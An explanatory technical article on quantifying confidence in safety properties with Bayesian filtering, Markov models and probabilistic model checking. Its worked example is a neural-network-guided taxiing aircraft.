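# Measuring Confidence in Safety Properties with Probability Distributions and Bayesian Updating

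## What does it mean to attach a probability to a safety property?

An assurance measure is a probability that expresses how confident engineers are that a system has a desired property, such as an aircraft keeping close to the middle of a runway. To compute one, engineers describe the system and its surroundings with uncertain variables, calculate the probability that the property holds, and update it as sensor readings and test results come in. The method combines the written safety arguments common in high-risk industries with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief. Much of the recent interest is in systems that contain machine learning, whose errors engineers cannot predict from a design document.

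### Assurance cases and learned components

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or otherwise fit for its purpose. When the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The rail, car, nuclear, aviation, medical and defence industries now use safety cases.

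The argument is usually structured as a tree. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, draw a small one for a heating system's software. The top claim, that the system is safe at all times, rests on the claims that the control function is safe, that the monitoring function is safe, and that the two are independent. Results from simulation, testing and formal proof support these claims. A reader can accept every box in such a diagram and still not know how much to trust the top claim. Most safety arguments are inductive, as Hawkins notes, so the evidence makes the conclusion likely without proving it. A safety case can also be worthless even if it looks complete. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed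 the key dangers.

The question is harder for learned components, the parts of a system that developers train from data instead of writing out as rules. The standard example in this literature, from Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, is an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A camera on the wing points towards the nose, and a neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters uses each picture to estimate the cross-track error, the horizontal distance between the nose wheel and the runway centreline. A conventional controller then steers by that estimate. Nobody can tell from reading the parameters when the estimate will be wrong. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023; first presented in 2019) warns that such components may meet conditions unlike their training data, and that the resulting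 errors can pass from sensing to steering.

### Random variables and Bayes' rule

A random variable is a quantity whose value is uncertain, and its probability distribution gives the probability of each possible value or range of values. For example, a distribution for the cross-track error might give a 70% probability that the aircraft is within half a metre of the centreline, a 25% probability that it is between half a metre and 2 m away, and a 5% probability that it is further out. Adding the first two figures gives a 95% probability that the aircraft is within 2 m.

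Bayes' rule says how such a probability should change after an observation. For a hypothesis H and an observation E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis H before observing E. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of H after observing E. P(E | H), the probability of observing E if H is true, comes from the observation model. P(E) is the probability of observing E whether or not H is true.

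Suppose engineers assign a 90% probability to the aircraft being within 2 m of the centreline, and a separate monitor then raises an alarm. Based on tests, they estimate that the monitor raises an alarm 10% of the time when the aircraft is within 2 m and 80% of the time when it is outside. The probability of being within 2 m and getting an alarm is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability of being outside and getting an alarm is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Given the alarm, the posterior probability of being within 2 m is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08), or about 53%. If there had been no alarm, the same calculation would have given about 98%. These results depend on the estimated alarm rates, so if the engineers measured those rates in clear weather and the aircraft is now in fog, the 53% may be badly wrong.

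### Properties, claims and measures

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) defines assurance as justified confidence that an item (a component, system or service) has the relevant assurance properties. An assurance property is a logical, possibly probabilistic, characteristic related to what the system can do or how dependable it is. An assurance claim applies one or more of these properties to a particular item, though the paper soon uses "claim" and "property" interchangeably. An assurance measure is a probabilistic statement of confidence that the property holds.

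Their two runway examples differ in what is at stake. The property "the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline" is about reliability: professional pilots supplied the performance objectives behind it, and an aircraft 3 m off the line has failed at its task while still sitting on solid pavement. The property "the aircraft does not veer off the sides of the runway" is about safety. If w is the width of the pavement, the measures are

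P(|cross-track error| < 2 m) and P(|cross-track error| < w/2).

On any real runway, w/2 is well over 2 m, so at any moment the safety measure cannot be lower than the reliability measure. The stricter property is therefore a useful early warning.

According to a footnote in the same paper, when the property is itself probabilistic, its measure is either 0 or 1. The probability is already part of the property, so a model with every number fixed either satisfies it or doesn't. For example, Calinescu and colleagues describe a currency-trading system that must complete its workflows with probability at least 0.9. If such a model of that system gives a completion probability of 0.93, the requirement holds in the model and the measure is 1, whereas a completion probability of 0.88 would make the measure 0.

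However, the footnote is right only while the numbers in the model stay fixed. When engineers do not know the completion probability and give it its own distribution, the statement "the completion probability is at least 0.9" becomes uncertain, and its probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Claims about long-run failure rates are uncertain in the same way.

### The state, the failure probability and the model

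The statement "we are 95% sure that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline now" is about the state, meaning the values of the variables that describe the system and its surroundings at one moment. The next camera image may change that confidence. The statement "we are 95% sure that the probability of a runway excursion is below one in a million per taxi operation" is about the failure probability, the unknown long-run chance that the system fails on one unit of use. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) set one in a million as an illustrative target for the same taxiing aircraft. They distinguish between assessing risk during a single mission and revising it between missions, possibly across a whole fleet.

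Neither figure can be converted into the other. An aircraft that never leaves the 2 m band may still have a measure of 95% at each moment because its camera is poor, and an aircraft with an excellent record may be heading off the pavement right now.

Bayes' rule can also update a failure probability, using counts of successes and failures as evidence. Denney and Pai give an example with invented numbers for a safeguard that should switch off a neural network's guidance when it goes wrong. The safeguard fails in 8 of 32 flight tests, so the prior for its success rate centres on 24/32, or 0.75. In service it then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. Combining these counts with the test results moves the centre to 30/42, or about 0.714. With their distributions, the probability that the safeguard works more than 70% of the time falls from about 76% to about 60%.

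High confidence that a failure probability is low can also leave substantial risk. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, point out that the chance of failure on the next use is the average of the possible failure probabilities, weighted by how strongly one believes in each. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the failure probability is below a target of one in a million, but believes there is a 5% chance that it is one in a hundred. The chance of failure on the next use is then about one in 2,000, some 500 times the target. The paper reports a similar effect among 12 safety experts who judged a nuclear safety function. Three doubted the function and gave it a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90% confident that the failure probability was below one in a hundred, yet the average implied by their beliefs was about one in a hundred.

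The literature distinguishes chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Some software engineers once denied that probability applied to programs, since a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, answer that nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when they will occur, and that a failure probability describes this variation in the world. Similarly, the trained taxiing network always gives the same estimate for the same image, but the images vary. The failure probability is itself unknown, which adds epistemic uncertainty. More testing reduces that uncertainty but not the chance variation. The aircraft has a definite present position, so doubt about it is only lack of knowledge,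 while doubt about where it will be in two seconds involves both kinds of uncertainty.

What a percentage means also depends on the school of statistics it comes from. Bishop and colleagues consider a system that handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, which supports 99% confidence that its probability of failure on demand is below one in a thousand. A Bayesian can start from a flat prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, and find that 99% of the posterior lies between zero and one in a thousand. That range is a credible interval, meaning that the unknown value lies inside it with probability 99%, given the prior and the model.

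A classical statistician treats the failure probability as a fixed number and so gives it no distribution. They would say instead that if the true value were one in a thousand or worse, a run this clean would occur no more than about 1% of the time. The 99% in a confidence interval is how often the method captures the true value over many repetitions, not the probability that this particular interval contains it. In this example the two calculations agree almost exactly, which helps to explain why people confuse them, but a different prior would change only the credible interval. The 2 m band on the runway is a credible interval, and Asaadi and colleagues give it a probability of about 95% in one of their test scenarios.

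Both kinds of interval depend on the model being right, which is itself uncertain. The 4,602 demands support the 99% figure only if the testers recognise every failure and the test demands arise as they would in real use. If the testers miss a tenth of the failures, or leave out the rare inputs that cause most of them, the calculation will not reveal it, and further clean tests of the same kind will still raise the confidence. Bishop and colleagues expect the effect of such doubts to be hard to quantify and probably to need expert judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues add doubts about whether the data are complete and valid, whether the software that runs the model is correct, and whether people have applied the model properly. In the runway example, the 95% figure depends on the link between images and positions being the same on the runway as in the simulator runs that supplied the data.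 Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of the possibilities it allows is the true one, and a misspecified model can give very confident answers.

### From modelling the argument to modelling the system

Early attempts to quantify such confidence started from the argument. *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2011) turned part of a safety argument into a Bayesian network, a diagram of random variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The claim was that the autopilot of an experimental NASA aircraft correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Each piece of evidence became a variable with five levels, from "very low" to "very high" confidence. The paper assigned 0.9 to a wind-tunnel calibration because that was the experiment's confidence level, and used subjective judgement to assign 0.9 to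 a proof that the code was correct. It then used weighted averages to calculate confidence in the claim from confidence in the evidence.

Denney and colleagues said the main challenge was to justify and validate this model, including its weights and its assumptions about which variables are independent. This challenge is serious because no measurement would show that the 0.9 for the proof should have been 0.8, and critics have since shown that calculations of this type can give implausible results.

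*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) proposed keeping the safety case up to date throughout a system's life, with monitoring data prompting changes to the argument. The 2019 work on components kept the argument for breaking large properties into smaller ones, but took the numbers from a statistical model of the neural network's errors. The 2020 paper extended the measures to the whole aircraft. Asaadi and colleagues explain that a good component is not enough, because the aircraft can still stray beyond 2 m while the network estimates its position accurately.

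They give two reasons for abandoning the argument's structure. First, confidence figures drawn from arguments rely on subjective data, which makes repeatable, objective validation difficult, whereas engineers can compare a system model's predicted positions with recorded ones, as the three did in a flight simulator. Second, an argument exists mainly to convince people, and it makes sense to revise it between missions, but an aircraft that may have to slow down or stop needs a number it can use while it is still moving.

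Researchers are still developing argument-based methods. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, compare how much effort three of these methods take. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use operating data and a deliberately non-Bayesian rule to update confidence in individual claims. The written argument is still needed when there is a model of the system. Asaadi and colleagues mainly apply their measures to properties that engineers can reasonably quantify, so the written argument has to cover everything else, including the reasons for believing the model.

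## How does a model of the system's state produce that probability, and how do observations change it?

The runway alarm example applied Bayes' rule to a single moment. To follow an aircraft along the runway, engineers also have to describe how its state tends to change from one moment to the next. They can then predict how a probability distribution over the state will change over time, and update it whenever a reading arrives.

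### States, transitions and readings

The model is a stochastic process, a collection of random variables indexed by time. Engineers divide time into steps and write xₖ for the state at step k and yₖ for the sensor reading at that step. They then supply a prior P(x₀) for the starting state, a transition model P(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) for the probability of each state given the previous one, and an observation model P(yₖ | xₖ) for the probability of each reading given the current state.

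A small version of the runway problem needs only three states. "Centre" means within 2 m of the centreline, "edge" means further out but still on the pavement, and "off" means off the pavement. In each step the aircraft moves with these probabilities:

| From | To centre | To edge | To off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row makes "off" an absorbing state, so an aircraft that has left the pavement does not return. The numbers are fictional and describe a very unsafe aircraft, which would leave the runway after an average of only 90 steps from the centre. Smaller probabilities, such as one in a million, would be more realistic but harder to follow.

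A sensor produces one of two reports at each step:

| True state | Report of "centre" | Report of "edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Edge | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Off | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the sensor always reports something. A column need not add up to 1, because it gives the probabilities of the same report in different situations. Bayes' rule uses one such column, with the figures 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for the three situations.

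Two assumptions make such a short description possible. The first is the Markov property, which means that if you know the current state, earlier states don't help you predict the next one. The second is that, given the current state, a reading does not depend on earlier states or readings. This assumption fails when, for instance, a dirty lens spoils many images in a row.

As Murphy notes in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2002), the Markov property requires the time a system spends in a state to follow a geometric distribution. In the runway example, an aircraft at the edge has a 60% chance of still being there at the next step, whether it has just arrived or has been there for ten steps. But a real aircraft that has been drifting outwards for ten steps is at greater risk than one that has just crossed the 2 m line and is turning back. Engineers can fix this by adding information to the state,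 such as the aircraft's heading or the time it has already spent at the edge. Whether the Markov property holds therefore depends partly on what they include in the state, and each addition makes the model larger.

### Predicting and updating

Bayesian filtering keeps only the current distribution over the state and revises it at each step, which takes the same amount of computation every time. In principle, engineers could instead apply Bayes' rule once to the entire history of readings, but *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson, 2023) explains that this calculation grows with every new reading until the computer can't keep up in real time. Filtering alternates between two equations.

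The prediction step moves the distribution forward before the next reading arrives:

P(xₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁) = Σ P(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) × P(xₖ₋₁ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

The sum runs over all possible previous states. For each of them, it multiplies the probability that the system was there by the probability of moving from there to xₖ. The update step is Bayes' rule, with the prediction as the prior:

P(xₖ | y₁ … yₖ) = P(yₖ | xₖ) × P(xₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / Zₖ

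Zₖ is the sum of the numerator over all states, and corresponds to P(E) in the basic rule. If the state is a continuous quantity such as a distance, integrals replace the sums, but nothing else changes.

Suppose the current belief is 80% centre, 20% edge and 0% off, or (0.8, 0.2, 0) for short. Prediction gives:

- centre: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82
- edge: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16
- off: 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02

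Now the sensor reports "edge". Multiplying each predicted probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.082, 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.128 and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. These add up to 0.228, and dividing each by that total gives about (0.36, 0.56, 0.08). If the sensor had reported "centre" instead, the same steps with likelihoods 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would have given about (0.956, 0.041, 0.003).

The assurance measure is the total probability of the states in which the property holds. For the property "the aircraft is on the runway", it is the sum of the centre and edge probabilities: 0.98 after the prediction, 0.92 after a report of "edge" and 0.997 after a report of "centre". For the stricter property "the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline", only the centre probability counts. The measure is then 0.82 after the prediction, and it falls to 0.36 after a report of "edge" or rises to 0.956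 after a report of "centre". Asaadi and colleagues divide the width of the runway more finely, into nine intervals, and add up the probabilities of the seven that lie within 2 m of the centreline.

A report of "edge" leaves a 36% probability that the aircraft is in the centre, even though the sensor is right at least 80% of the time, because the aircraft was probably in the centre to begin with and a 10% rate of false reports therefore produces many of them. The reading does not reduce the risk on average. The model gives a 22.8% chance of an "edge" report and a 77.2% chance of a "centre" report, and the average probability of being off the runway, weighted by those chances, is 2%, the same as before the reading. But the reading separates the worrying situations from the others, so that the aircraft can slow down only in the worrying ones.

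The updated distribution becomes the starting point for the next prediction. From (0.36, 0.56, 0.08), the next prediction is about (0.51, 0.35, 0.14). A second report of "edge" changes this to (0.11, 0.62, 0.27), while a report of "centre" changes it to (0.84, 0.13, 0.02). A second "edge" report in a row therefore raises the probability of having left the runway from 8% to 27%. This increase is justified only if the second report is new evidence and doesn't just repeat the first report's mistake.

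### Hidden Markov models, Kalman filters and dynamic Bayesian networks

The runway example is a hidden Markov model. The state takes one of a limited number of values, it is hidden because only the readings are visible, and two tables of probabilities define the model. Särkkä and Svensson note that models like this are common in speech recognition and telecommunications. They are useful for safety work because the tables can hold any pattern of errors, such as a sensor that is good in the centre and poor at the edge, or one that is wrong more often on one side than on the other. However, the states are coarse, so an aircraft 2.1 m from the line and one about to drop off the pavement are both classed as "edge".

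A Kalman filter applies the same two steps to a state made up of one or more continuous quantities. In its model, both the movement and the readings are linear functions of the state, plus random errors that follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Every distribution in the cycle is then also Gaussian, so the filter only has to track a mean and a variance (the square of the standard deviation).

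In the simplest case the state is a single number that wanders at random. The prediction step leaves the mean m where it is and adds the variance Q of the movement, which gives the predicted variance P. When a reading y arrives with error variance R, the update is

new mean = m + P / (P + R) × (y − m)

new variance = P − P² / (P + R)

The gain, P / (P + R), is the fraction of the difference between the reading and the prediction that the filter adds to the prediction. If the aircraft's predicted position is 0.5 m right of the centreline, and P and R are both 0.25 m², the gain is one half. A reading of 1.5 m then moves the mean to 1.0 m and reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 m to about 0.35 m. The probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline is now about 99.8%.

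The second formula does not contain y, so the updated standard deviation does not depend on the reading. A reading of 10.5 m, which would make most people suspect the sensor, would move the mean to 5.5 m and leave the standard deviation at 0.35 m. After that single reading, the filter would put the aircraft outside the 2 m band with near certainty. This happens because the Gaussian assumption implies that very large sensor errors almost never occur, so the filter treats a strange reading as a sign that the aircraft has moved.

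Särkkä and Svensson describe two common repairs. One replaces the Gaussian with a Student's t-distribution, which gives large errors more probability. The other assumes that each reading is normal with some probability and otherwise a glitch that could fall anywhere in a wide range. Under this second model, the reading of 10.5 m would barely move the estimate. Neither repair fits the Kalman formulas, so engineers have to use approximations. A popular one is the particle filter, which *State-Space Abstractions for Probabilistic Inference* (2018) classes as a Monte Carlo method. The computer follows many simulated states and gives more weight to those that agree with the readings.

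Asaadi and colleagues don't use a Kalman filter on their taxiing aircraft because it assumes that sensor errors average zero and have the same spread for every reading. The textbook version does allow a different error variance at each step, but someone has to supply that variance, and the filter can't work it out from a blurred picture. A neural network's errors depend heavily on the image, so the second objection still stands.

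Hidden Markov models and Kalman filters are both special cases of dynamic Bayesian networks. *Kalman filter demystified* (2018) explains that the two models were developed in separate research communities and that their calculations looked unrelated until this common framework arrived. Thomas Dean and Keiji Kanazawa coined the term in 1989. In a dynamic Bayesian network, the state is a set of variables instead of a single one, and arrows show which variables directly affect which, both within a time step and from one step to the next. The word "dynamic" refers to the system, as Murphy explains, and the arrows stay the same over time. Engineers specify two neighbouring steps and copy the pattern as many times as they need, which they call unrolling the network.

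The main benefit of a dynamic Bayesian network is that it needs far fewer probabilities than a single transition table. A system with ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether it is foggy, whether the camera is working and whether the brakes are on, has 1,024 possible states, so a table of the transitions between them would have more than a million entries. If each variable depends on only three variables from the previous step, the network needs eight probabilities per variable, or 80 altogether. Engineers can discuss 80 numbers with a pilot or estimate them from a modest amount of data.

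The calculations do not always get faster to the same extent. When one reading depends on several hidden variables, observing it can link them even if they evolve separately. An odd camera image could mean fog or a faulty camera, so evidence for fog makes a fault less likely. Murphy shows that because of such links, the time an exact update takes usually grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables.

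The arrows can also represent the effect of a wrong estimate on the aircraft's motion, which the three-state example leaves out. If the aircraft is at the edge and the neural network wrongly puts it in the centre, the controller won't steer back, and the chance of running off the pavement is higher than usual. In a plain hidden Markov model the readings have no effect on the next state, so the 10% chance of going from edge to off has to be an average over good and bad estimates. The model that Asaadi and colleagues built has arrows from the previous estimates of position and heading to the next true position, so it can treat a wrong estimate both as misleading evidence and as a cause of danger.

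### Forecasting

To look ahead, engineers repeat the prediction step without an update. From the prediction (0.82, 0.16, 0.02), a second step gives

- centre: 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.827
- edge: 0.82 × 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.137
- off: 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.036

The probability of being off the runway is about 5% after three steps and 13% after ten. Even as that probability rises, the probability of being in the central 2 m band hardly changes at first, because aircraft that return from the edge replace those that leave the centre.

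The forecast depends on the latest sensor reading. The chance of being off the runway one step later is about 13.5% after an "edge" reading and 0.7% after a "centre" reading. An aircraft could use these probabilities to decide whether to brake.

How far ahead to look depends on what the forecast is for. Asaadi and colleagues chose six steps of a third of a second each, based on how long the aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after crossing the 2 m limit, given its top taxiing speed and the runway's dimensions. A shorter forecast might leave too little time to stop. A longer one is less useful because it becomes less certain the further it extends past the last reading, and new camera readings will soon replace it.

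A forecast describes what will happen if the system keeps following the transition model. If the aircraft brakes because a runway excursion is forecast, the old transition probabilities no longer apply. The excursion may then never happen even though the forecast was accurate, so engineers checking forecasts against records have to track when someone acted on them.

### Being safe now and staying safe

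Each of these figures applies to one moment, but passengers and regulators usually care about the whole trip. If the risk of a violation is 0.001 at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) calls a limit on the probability of a violation at a single step "stage-wise" and a limit on the probability of any violation during the entire run "mission-wide". It describes the mission-wide limit as arguably more meaningful for some tasks, such as driving without a collision, but harder to handle because the probability covers whole trajectories rather than single states.

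If the steps are not independent, a risk of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps is compatible with a mission risk anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. The upper limit comes from Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one violation is no larger than the sum of the per-step risks, here 1. The mission risk is lowest when violations always occur together. If one mission in a thousand violates the property at every step and the rest never do, the risk is 0.001 both at each step and for the mission as a whole.

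An engineer could use the inequality as a design rule. To guarantee a 99% chance of a clean run over 1,000 steps, the risk at each step would have to be at most one in 100,000. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) criticises this approach for becoming very conservative on long missions, because per-step limits ignore how violations are correlated over time. The risk allowed at each step approaches zero, so the controller may refuse actions that carry little real risk.

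In the three-state example, the distinction matters for staying in the centre but not for leaving the runway. If the aircraft is known to start in the centre and the model runs for 20 steps without readings, the probability that it is in the centre at step 20 is about 72%. The probability that it has been there the whole time is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, because an aircraft that ends up in the centre has often been to the edge and back. The probability that the aircraft is off the runway at step 20 and the probability that it has left at any point are both about 18%, because the model never returns an aircraft from "off". Making a failure state absorbing therefore lets us calculate the probability of failure during a whole mission from the state probabilities at its end.

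Asaadi and colleagues compute a separate sum for each time step, although they describe their measures as covering the duration of taxiing. A display that shows 95% all the way down the runway therefore does not mean there is a 95% chance that the aircraft stayed within 2 m the whole way.

### Model checking for whole missions

Probabilistic model checking is the standard tool for questions about whole runs. An engineer writes a Markov chain (states and transition probabilities, as in the first table above) and a precise question about its behaviour over time, and a program calculates the answer. The best-known programs are PRISM and Storm. The field began in the 1980s as a way to check algorithms that make random choices (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025). Engineers have since used it on airbags, pacemakers, satellites and railway equipment.

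The questions are written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually", "always" and "within 20 steps". In one such language, PCTL, the question "what is the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the runway?" is

P=? [ F off ]

where F stands for "eventually". For the example the answer is 1. The aircraft keeps returning to the edge, and every step there carries a 10% chance of going off, so sooner or later it will. An engineer has to add a time limit to get a useful answer.

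With a time limit, the calculation can run backwards from the end. With one step left, the chance of going off is 0.10 from the edge and 0 from the centre. With two steps left, an aircraft at the edge can go off immediately (0.10) or stay at the edge and go off at the next step (0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06), for a total of 0.16. An aircraft in the centre must first move to the edge, so its risk is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Repeating this gives the risk for any number of steps, from every starting state at once. An engineer can then average these risks, weighted by the current belief. For (0.8, 0.2, 0), the two-step risk is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.036, the same as the forecast above.

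Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied model checking to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. They replaced the camera and its neural network with a table of error probabilities, estimated from test images, and added simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement. They then used PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft would ever leave the taxiway (more than 8 m from the centreline) or point more than 35 degrees away from the centreline. The aircraft started on the centreline, heading straight. Each calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, even for a run of 30 steps.

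The tool can handle much larger models. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than ten billion states. They also warn that the analysis requires a lot of computation when a model has many components or when the probabilities are very low, and in safety work they nearly always are. Statistical model checking requires less computation. It simulates many runs and counts how many fail, which gives an approximate answer with a known margin of error. However, an event with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in 100,000 simulated runs.

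Model checking is mostly done at design time and filtering while the system is running, but the two can be combined, as in Calinescu and colleagues' work on software that reconfigures itself. One of their examples is an unmanned underwater vehicle with several sensors. When a sensor's measurement rate changes, the software uses PRISM to look for a combination of speed and active sensors that still meets the requirements. If it finds none within two seconds, the vehicle must stop.

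### Where the probabilities come from

These calculations take the numbers in the tables as given. Asaadi and colleagues list the main ways to get a model: ask experts how the system behaves, translate a formal description of it, or fit a statistical model to data from simulations and recorded runs. They also allow combinations of these methods. For systems with learned components, they rely on experts and data because a formal description is often missing.

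For conventional parts, physics provides much of the model. A car's next position is its current position plus its speed multiplied by the time step, with some random error for bumps and small steering movements. Radar measures a target's distance and angle, and both can be calculated from the target's position using geometry. Särkkä and Svensson derive such observation models for cars, pendulums and radar, so engineers only have to measure the sizes of the random errors. No such formula predicts a neural network's mistakes from a picture of a runway, so engineers have to estimate those error rates from tests.

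Data are scarce for the events that matter most, such as aircraft leaving the runway. If engineers estimate probabilities by dividing counts, a transition that never occurs in the data gets a probability of zero. This is dangerous because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero. If the table gave no chance of moving from edge to off, and the starting belief also put "off" at zero, the calculated probability that the aircraft is on the runway would stay at 100% after any number of alarming reports. A prior that gives every transition some probability avoids this.

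Asaadi and colleagues started from a uniform prior for the transition probabilities and adjusted it using simulation data. They see this choice as an advantage because readings that look unlike the data used to build the model then produce a uniform distribution over positions, which seems a fair way to express ignorance. But "uniform" here means each of the nine intervals gets the same probability. Seven of the nine lie within 2 m of the centreline, so complete ignorance would produce an assurance measure of 78%. The same ignorance would produce a much lower figure if the intervals were wider near the middle and narrower outside.

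Engineers can also treat the table entries as uncertain and give them distributions. Murphy draws such parameters as extra variables in the network, with arrows to every time step, because the same unknown value applies throughout. Suppose the 10% chance of going from edge to off comes from 100 recorded steps at the edge, of which 30 led to the centre, 60 stayed at the edge and 10 went off. With a uniform prior, 95% of the posterior for that chance lies between about 5.5% and 17%. If the true value is at the bottom of this range, the risk of leaving the runway within 20 steps of starting in the centre is about 11%. If it is at the top, the risk is about 28%, compared with 18% when the chance is fixed at 10%. These figures keep the chances of returning to the centre and staying at the edge in the same ratio as before.

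This uncertainty does not average out during a mission. A gust of wind at one step is little help in predicting the next, but if the true chance of going off the edge is 17%, it is 17% every time the aircraft reaches the edge, and the same is true for every other aircraft of the same design.

Păsăreanu and colleagues dealt with the problem by calculating confidence intervals with a program called FACT. It used the number of times each outcome had occurred in their tests to calculate a range for the probability of leaving the taxiway. FACT could not get beyond four steps within two hours, whereas the ordinary calculation in PRISM took a fraction of a second for 30 steps. To compute the ranges, they also ignored every transition that did not appear in the data, so the ranges do not account for unexpected events that might be a safety concern.

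Other methods give each transition probability a lower and an upper limit, then calculate the best and worst results within those limits. Kwiatkowska and colleagues count these uncertain Markov models among the field's recent extensions and link them to models built from data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses a version of these models for camera-guided systems, on the grounds that existing safety guarantees depend on rigid assumptions, such as errors having a known limit or a single known distribution. Păsăreanu and colleagues' intervals require test images that represent real use and come from a fixed distribution, and they call relaxing these assumptions a challenging task for future research.

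## How are the errors of a learned component put into the model?

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that developers train a neural network on labelled examples, typically without a formal statement of what it must do. To get the network's observation model, engineers run the network on inputs with known answers and record its mistakes.

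Some of those mistakes are harmless. Păsăreanu and colleagues worked backwards from a taxiing aircraft's controller to find which wrong estimates could take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and pointing right, a network that estimates it is in the centre and pointing right is wrong, but the controller steers left either way. They turned the acceptable sequences of estimates into a run-time monitor. In their model, the monitor keeps the aircraft safe however wrong the network is, but the chance that the network breaks the monitor's conditions and triggers an intervention approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This limits the monitor's usefulness, so engineers still need to know how often the errors occur.

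### Predicting the error from the image

In 2019 Asaadi and colleagues trained a second model, a Gaussian process, to predict the errors of the first. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and here each function takes an image and returns the network's error in metres. They assumed that the errors on any collection of images have a joint Gaussian distribution, and that the more alike two images are, the more strongly their errors are correlated.

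Each image contains 216,000 numbers (360 × 200 pixels in three colours), and Gaussian processes work poorly with so many inputs. The three researchers used as inputs instead the values that the network computes in its first fully connected layer, after the layers that process the image. They compressed these values with principal components analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then clustered the results and used the clusters to pick 600 training samples from 5,600. A flight simulator supplied the aircraft's true position for every image.

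Write X for the compressed features of the 600 images, E for the network's errors on them, and X′ for the features of new images. K(A, B) is a table of the assumed covariances between the images in A and those in B. The errors on the new images then have a Gaussian posterior with

mean = K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ E

covariance = K(X′, X′) − K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, X′)

This is the standard formula. The version printed in the paper leaves out the first K(X′, X) in the covariance.

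The formulas are simple when there is only one training image. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 m before seeing any data, and the network was 0.4 m off on the training image. If the assumed correlation between the errors on that image and a new one is 0.8, the predicted error on the new image is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.3 m. The probability that the network is less than 1 m off on the new image is then about 99%.

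Asaadi and colleagues trained the taxiing network on images from clear days at noon, and the Gaussian process on a mixture of clear and overcast noons. On unseen images from those two conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted error and 91% within two. A Gaussian would give 68% and 95%, so errors more than two standard deviations from the prediction were nearly twice as common as they should have been. The predicted standard deviations were noticeably larger in fog at noon and in clear weather at 6 pm. They were also large for about the first 350 images of one clear noon run, where some errors fell outside two standard deviations. The researchers suspected that their 600 samples included too few from that stretch.

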